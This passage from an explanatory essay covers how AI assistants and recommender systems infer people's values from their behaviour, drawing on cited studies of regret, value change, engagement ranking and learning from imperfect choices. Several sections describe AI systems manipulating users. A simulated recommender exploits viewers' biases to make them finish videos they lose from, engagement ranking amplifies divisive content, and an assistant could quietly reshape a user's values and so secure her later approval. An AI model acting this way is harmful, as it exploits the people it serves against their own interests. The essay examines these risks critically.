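A person may have no regrets because they choose well, because they never look back, or because they hate admitting mistakes. If the assistant takes the lack of regret at face value, it makes the opposite error and concludes that every choice was right, which brings back the greedy story. To tell these explanations apart, it would have to know how the person's feelings relate to their real interests, but it was using regret because it didn't know those interests.

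Ordinary regret can also mislead, because people regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. Dana may be sorry she missed a party only because it happened to be a good one. If her employer had forbidden her to leave, "I wish I'd gone" would not be a sign of a mistake, but it would still be good evidence that she wanted to go, and better evidence than her refusal.

Shared judgements of error are the other obvious source of normative assumptions. Nearly everyone would say that a person who walks to a closed café has made a mistake, whatever that person feels about it, so such judgements can identify mistakes in the record of someone who regrets nothing. They can also indicate that most choices of someone who regrets everything were fine. But they work badly for people with unusual values. Most observers might think a monk is making a mistake by fasting and sleeping on a hard floor, and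 an assistant that adopted their view would try to make him comfortable.

A cautious rule would treat a choice as a mistake only when both the person and most observers see it that way. If someone regrets everything, the observers would then decide which choices count as mistakes. The assistant would leave the monk alone, and also a person who regrets nothing but walks to closed cafés. That seems acceptable, because overriding a choice that someone stands by is usually worse than failing to correct a small mistake. But leaving a smoker alone because she insists that she has no regrets could allow serious harm.

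Some proposals avoid both regret and observers. Armstrong also suggested defining a person's reward as the one they believe themselves to have. Turchin and Denkenberger object that few people have a nearly complete picture of their own values, and that some might deny a correct description. They also summarise a suggestion by Luke Muehlhauser, who distinguishes three systems behind human choices. One plans by thinking about consequences, another repeats whatever worked before, and a third reacts almost like a reflex. He would count only the first. This would sensibly exclude a habit of late-night scrolling, but it might also exclude the impulse to comfort a crying child. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that people rather arbitrarily divide the mind into "values" to preserve and "biases" to correct, and none of these proposals removes that difficulty, as each makes the division in a different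 place.

### Limits on acting on the inference

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Dana wanted, it shouldn't necessarily do it. She may sincerely prefer an evening with her sister to meeting a deadline, but the assistant still shouldn't forge a sick note for her employer. If she wants to avoid her sister, her sister still has a claim not to be lied to. Other people also have claims about how the assistant learns what Dana wants, because chat histories contain messages from both sides and Dana's sister never agreed to have hers analysed.

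The law sets some of these limits. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal someone's religious or philosophical beliefs, and a value profile with a very high score for tradition might sometimes reveal such beliefs.

Developers also add fixed rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave. Under this description, models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should also treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values. So if Dana tells her assistant to decline her sister's invitation, it should normally do so, even if her log suggests that family comes first. This is a sensible limit on inference from behaviour, because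 her instruction is about this invitation, while the log only covers similar cases. "Ordinarily" allows exceptions, such as an instruction that Dana plainly gave by mistake.

In *Personalisation within Bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) worry that models tailored to individuals could reinforce people's biases, invade their privacy and divide society further. They propose three levels of restriction. Governments would set limits that apply to everybody, companies and other organisations could add their own, and users would adjust the model's behaviour within those limits.

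This is a reasonable division for limits that protect other people. Neither Dana nor a company that wants to keep her as a customer can decide whether her assistant may deceive her sister. Laws have the best claim to settle such questions, at least in democracies, though they change slowly and differ between countries. A developer's rules can apply to users everywhere, even though none of those users voted on them. Publishing the rules helps because people can then at least object to them.

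It is less clear that the same order should apply to conditions about what Dana values. The assistant should accept good evidence from anyone about whether she was free to leave work, because that is a fact. Whether an evening of scrolling was a lapse is more of a judgement, and she has the strongest claim to make it. A company whose income depends on the time she spends in its app has a reason to assume that she wanted every minute. If that assumption is built into the software as a boundary condition, her behaviour can't correct it, so she should be able to see it and change it directly.

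Dana can also write rules that don't depend on the assistant understanding her. The rule "Never decline a relative without checking first" protects her even if the assistant has inferred the opposite of her values, and she only has to answer an occasional question.

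## Values that change and records the system has shaped

Suppose Dana's assistant has worked for her for a year. In spring she turned down nearly every invitation for nights when she had three hours of work due, but by autumn she was accepting most of them. A program that pools the whole year will estimate that she accepts about half, which is wrong for both seasons. A program that uses only the autumn records will predict her choices well for now, but those records don't show why she changed, so the program has no basis for predicting whether the change will last.

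P1 is the premise that a person's values hold fairly steady across both situations and time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from several fields which suggests that some preferences are much steadier than others. Hunger can make someone more impatient until the next meal. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Abstract values such as security and benevolence last far longer, though people generally come to care more about close relationships as they age. P1 is therefore doubtful for a value profile over thirty years but reasonable for one over a single year, although Dana could be an exception even then.

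### Four explanations for a change in behaviour

Dana may care more about her family than she did in spring, perhaps because her father fell ill. Her employer may have dropped its rule against leaving on busy nights. She may have tried a late dinner and found that it doesn't ruin the next day's work. Or the assistant may have influenced her by putting her sister's invitations at the top of the list.

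| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Her values changed | Other choices shift too, such as holidays and job offers, and the shift survives a return to the old circumstances |
| Her circumstances changed | The shift starts when something outside her changed, and reverses if that does |
| She learned how to get what she already wanted | The shift follows evenings that went better or worse than she expected, while the aims she describes stay the same |
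| The assistant influenced her | The shift shrinks when the assistant stops, or is smaller among similar people who never used it |

These explanations overlap, because an assistant influences people by changing things such as what they believe or which options they notice. A developer has to ask both what changed and what caused it.

The assistant could test its own influence by listing invitations in order of arrival during randomly chosen weeks. If Dana accepts 70% in ordinary weeks and 45% in the chosen weeks, and the difference holds up over enough weeks, the assistant's usual ordering affects which invitations Dana accepts. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the usual ordering may have had no effect or an effect that continued after it was removed. No similar experiment can isolate a change of values, which has to be inferred mostly by ruling out other explanations.

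### Learning from someone who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that people already know how to get what they want. In its setting, a person has a fixed reward function but discovers the rewards only by acting, and an observer sees the actions but not the rewards. For example, Dana might spend her free Thursday evenings trying climbing, a choir and a pub quiz to find out which she likes.

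In one of the two models, the learner is a no-regret learner, who may make any mistakes at first as long as the average loss from them shrinks towards zero. The learner's regret is the sum of these losses. If Dana's regret after *T* evenings is at most the square root of *T*, she loses at most 10 points over 100 evenings, an average of 0.1 per evening, and at most 100 points over 10,000 evenings, an average of 0.01.

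The other model is a Boltzmann learner, who applies the logistic choice rule to her current estimates of the rewards. Her estimates become more accurate over time, but she still sometimes picks worse options.

For the no-regret learner, the observer can find a good option simply by assuming that Dana's favourite is whatever she did last time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an assistant that chose evenings for her this way would lose at most one point more in total than she does. If the options come up in several kinds of situation, it would lose at most one extra point for each kind.

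No method can reliably learn how much a no-regret learner likes each option. Suppose Dana goes climbing every Thursday. She may love climbing and get nothing from the choir or the quiz, or she may enjoy all three equally. Her regret is zero either way, so watching her for longer doesn't help. An assistant that only books her climbing sessions can ignore the difference until the climbing hall closes and it has to suggest something else.

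The Boltzmann learner reveals more because she never settles on just one option. If Dana spends 60% of her Thursdays climbing, 30% at the choir and 10% at the quiz, and her consistency is fixed at 1, climbing is worth about 0.7 points more to her than the choir (the natural logarithm of 60/30), and the choir about 1.1 more than the quiz. Her early, badly informed choices distort these shares, but they count for less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error then shrinks, given a reference point for the rewards and as long as she doesn't nearly stop choosing any of the options.

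| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a logistic chooser with the true rewards would pick each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| How rewarding each option is | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The conjectures seem odd beside the guarantee below them, because anyone who knew all the rewards accurately could identify the best option. The open question, at least in the simple case with one kind of situation, is probably how fast the errors shrink.

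These are theorems about idealised learners, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. They also assume that the true rewards never change. If Dana really came to care more about her family in the summer, their methods would treat her spring refusals as mistakes she later corrected.

### When recommendations produce the record

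A recommender system chooses what to show a person, records what the person clicks, and uses the clicks to choose what to show next. Suppose a video app shows Dana six cooking clips and four travel clips. She likes both equally and opens half of each, so the app records three clicks on cooking and two on travel. The app favours whichever kind gets more clicks by setting the next day's mix in proportion to the square of the clicks, or 9 to 4. Cooking rises from 60% of her clips to 69%. If she keeps opening half of each kind, it rises to 84% on the third day and 96% on the fourth. A value profile based on her clicks would then show almost no interest in travel.

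The usual correction is to divide clicks by the number of clips shown. Three out of six is the same rate as two out of four, so the corrected figures show that Dana likes both kinds of clip equally. This works if the loop has changed only what she saw. If a week of cooking clips has given her a taste for cooking, the rates will differ too, and they will accurately describe a preference the app helped to create.

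*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which such a loop had lasting effects. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which was unintended. Changes in the mix of content in users' feeds helped the researchers distinguish the recommender's adaptation from persuasion or novelty. The users' values needn't have changed, however. The study suggests that such campaigns could uncover preferences a platform had missed, which may explain some of the lasting effect.

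### Two selves with one record

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *The Inversion Problem*, observe that recommenders predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this difference by comparing a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

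In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one person. After each video, there is a probability *p* that it hooked the impulsive self, in which case the person watches another without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets a value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Every video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and the impulsive self adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. The person's net benefit is

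(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Take *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. In the first five rows below, *q* is 0.8, so the person wants five videos. In the last row, *q* is 8/9 because the videos hold the reflective self's interest for longer.

| *p* | Videos wanted | Unwanted extra videos | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
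| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 if she visited | 0 | 0, because she stays away |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Two people in the table each watch nine videos, but one benefits nine times as much as the other, so a platform can't tell them apart by session length. If a platform made its videos steadily harder to stop watching, engagement would rise from five videos to ten, then drop to zero when the user's reflective self decided not to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who quit "cold turkey", often after being among the heaviest users.

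The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats longer sessions as a sign of happiness. The researchers note that a browser plug-in built to help its users would make the same mistake if it had only the same data. Dana's assistant would too, even if nobody profited from her time.

The platform can get better evidence by asking people. If they say they wanted five videos and the log shows nine, the four extra imply that *p* is 0.8. Satisfaction surveys also help, because satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer when *p* is higher than *q*, and eventually rises when *q* is higher. Minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, though, because keeping people from visiting at all would achieve it. A strong pull is not always bad either, because the features that make a video hard to leave may also make it more worth watching.

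The model counts only what the reflective self gets from the videos, which is a normative assumption that no log could confirm. The assumption suits late-night scrolling well, but it would be wrong about someone whose reflective self is needlessly strict and who benefits from an occasional evening of silly videos.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

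The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24, according to the preprint by Milli and colleagues (2023). Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, and they didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. But they reported feeling happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

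The researchers also built a feed from the tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets the person already agreed with. People's survey answers also do not always match what they would endorse on reflection, since they may be describing the reader they would like to be.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compare engagement with Schwartz's values directly. They recruited 715 American users of X, as Twitter is now called, in autumn 2024. A language model rated the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers compared these ratings with users' own value profiles. The posts matched users' values moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation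 of −0.15. Different kinds of engagement gave quite different results:

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| In posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| In posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| In posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the system shows them more, and they argue again. This is plausible but untested. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of the actions, or about 65, were replies. In a replication, the ranking still correlated clearly negatively with Democrats' values, but slightly positively with Republicans' values.

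Systems that infer values should treat different actions differently, because following an account or reposting something seems to reflect people's values better than replying does. An assistant that measured Dana's interest in a subject by the length of her messages about it might rank her quarrels with her landlord among her top interests.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also supports giving more weight to what people say they want. Young American adults arranged news feeds for imaginary people with particular stated values, and the study found that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement. But personalisation based on behaviour isn't generally harmful. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which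 personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though some gained much more than others.

### Is it more dangerous to know someone's biases?

Earlier methods for inferring values from imperfect behaviour need a model of the person's mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that such a model is more dangerous for a system to have than knowledge of the person's values.

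In one simulation, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos a day and gets a reward only if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that relate to preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. Each user has matching numbers for what they enjoy and which tricks work on them. If *D* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *E* is the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the chance that the user finishes the video is exp(−*D* − *E*). Finishing it is worth 10 − 100*D* to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else.

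Suppose one video has *D* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.7. The user would gain 5 points from it but has a 47% chance of finishing it. A second video has *D* = 0.13 and *E* = 0.13. The user would lose 3 points from it but has a 77% chance of finishing it, so a recommender with complete information about the user picks the second video.

Averaged over 150 simulated users, the results were similar:

| Recommender | Videos finished | Average benefit to the user |
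|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and biases, wants videos finished | 77% | −2.4 |
| Knows preferences and biases, picks what suits the user best | 46% | +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders designed to get users to finish videos. One was given only users' preferences at the start and another only their biases, and both were equally good at getting videos finished. The first initially recommended videos closer to what users enjoyed, while the second exploited their biases. As each learned the rest from users' behaviour, both moved towards the same average loss of 2.4 points.

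The comparison depends heavily on how the model is set up. Preferences and biases have the same effect on viewing, and satisfying a bias is worth nothing to the user, so a recommender can't do better for users by knowing their biases. The gap would narrow if people enjoyed cliffhangers and widen if they hated being manipulated. The number 10 is also arbitrary. If finishing any video were worth 10 points more, the fully informed recommender's users would gain about 5 points on average instead of losing 2.4, but they would still gain more, about 8 points, with the recommender that picked what suited them.

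The simulated users also come back every day, no matter how much they lose. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self would eventually stay away, which would give a company that wanted to keep its customers some reason to hold back.

Both recommenders in the table know the user's biases, but only one does harm. The simulation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Gorman and Armstrong's: a system that knows people's biases is dangerous when its goal differs from theirs. Gorman and Armstrong advise learning values directly instead of working them out from behaviour and biases. This is sensible where people can say what they want, but otherwise the system still needs some account of their mistakes. Keeping biases out of a system at the start may only delay the problem, since the simulated recommender that initially knew only preferences soon learned the biases too.

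### Present values or an earlier statement of them

When a user's behaviour and stated values change together, a personal adviser has to choose whether to follow the change or keep to what the user said before. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, and one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever the user says now.

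In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks an adviser whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser reminds her of her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change of mind, but she could say either as an excuse.

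Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together about whether her values have changed. The adviser asks what changed and explains its doubts. It expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one with an obvious cause. The user has to justify the claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. If the answer remains unclear, the adviser keeps its existing picture of her. It usually gives her considered values the benefit of the doubt, but there are exceptions. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him anyway, and an adviser that held Huck to his considered view would have made him a worse person.

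This procedure is sensible, but it favours people who can explain themselves. Lang also warns that users may accept an adviser's false claims about them because it seems to know more than they do, and then change to match those claims.

Kanwal and Tran doubt that the earlier statement was ever a neutral starting point. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, so asking a question can help to create the answer. On their view, people partly form their preferences by using things, including AI systems. The designer's task is then to govern how a system changes its users, and Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints:

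- The system shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments.
- People should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should shift their preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline.
- It shouldn't add factual errors to the beliefs behind their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Suppose Dana's weight on family would have risen from 0.50 to 0.55 over the year with a minimal assistant, but rises to 0.70 with the one she has. Her assistant's influence then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 increase. Nobody can observe the same year with both assistants, so a developer would have to estimate the baseline from other people. The choice of baseline also matters. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison than no teaching.

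The limit on influence is there partly because an assistant can easily manufacture later endorsement. If it talked Dana into living for her job, she might warmly approve afterwards because her values had changed. Kanwal and Tran offer the constraints as a sketch. They don't say how much influence is too much, and they haven't tested the constraints on a working system.

### A convert and a person in a manic episode

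A man might tell his adviser in January that his career comes first, then in June join a strict religious community, refuse to work on its day of rest and plan to give away a tenth of his income. An adviser that still acted on what he said in January would keep booking client meetings on his day of rest, which would be plainly wrong.

Lang's procedure handles his case fairly well. The change is sudden and large, so the adviser asks about it, and Lang accepts that a transformative experience can be a good reason for a radical change. But the man may find the experience hard to put into words, and an adviser that kept asking for better reasons would push him back towards his old values. Since he only has to show that his values have changed, a few weeks of living by the new ones should be enough.

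Under Kanwal and Tran's constraints, how he converted matters. If a friend took him to a service, the adviser had no influence on the conversion that would need limiting. If a recommender had shown him the community's videos for months, there would be more reason to question the conversion, though an algorithm's role in introducing him to the faith wouldn't make his belief insincere. Whether he later endorses the conversion depends on when he is asked. He may be grateful after one year and have left the community after ten.

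Imagine a woman in a manic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy that can last for weeks and often brings overconfidence and reckless spending. She has slept three hours a night since Sunday and feels wonderful. She wants to resign and put her savings into a business she thought of on Tuesday. She says her old caution was only fear, and she no longer identifies with it.

To an adviser that looks only at her statements, she resembles the convert. She would report feeling estranged from an old aspiration, which Lang suggests treating as possible evidence that a person's values have really changed. She could also argue fluently for hours. An adviser that chased the horizon might help her spend everything she has. Lang leaves the design of advisers for people with very little self-insight to future work, and this case shows that the omission is large.

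Later endorsement works better here, because people often regret what they did in a manic episode. If she has had episodes before, her reaction to them is strong evidence. The limit on influence is less helpful if the baseline is to leave her alone. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline doesn't suit cases where a person is already doing something harmful, as in addiction. They cite work in bioethics that separates autonomous preferences from those formed under pathology, but they don't explain how a system should tell the two apart.

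The most useful evidence is about her health rather than her values, such as how little she sleeps, how fast she is spending and whether this has happened before. This evidence can still mislead, because mania sometimes brings intense religious feelings, and a healthy convert may stay up all night to pray. Suppose that one in ten changes this abrupt comes from mania, and that the warning signs appear in 80% of those cases and 5% of the others. Then 64% of the people with warning signs are manic, so an adviser that overruled everyone with those signs would be wrong about more than one in three of them.

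It would be better to ask both users to wait a week before doing anything irreversible, and to talk to someone they trust. This would do the convert little harm, could protect the woman's savings, and follows the constraint about keeping options open.

The adviser should get her permission in advance for anything stronger. While she is well, she could write down her warning signs and tell the adviser that, when they appear, it should hold large transfers for several days and urge her to call her doctor. The adviser should then follow these instructions over what she says during an episode, because she wrote them for that situation. The convert's statement in January that his career came first has no such authority, since he wasn't telling the adviser what to do if he found a faith.
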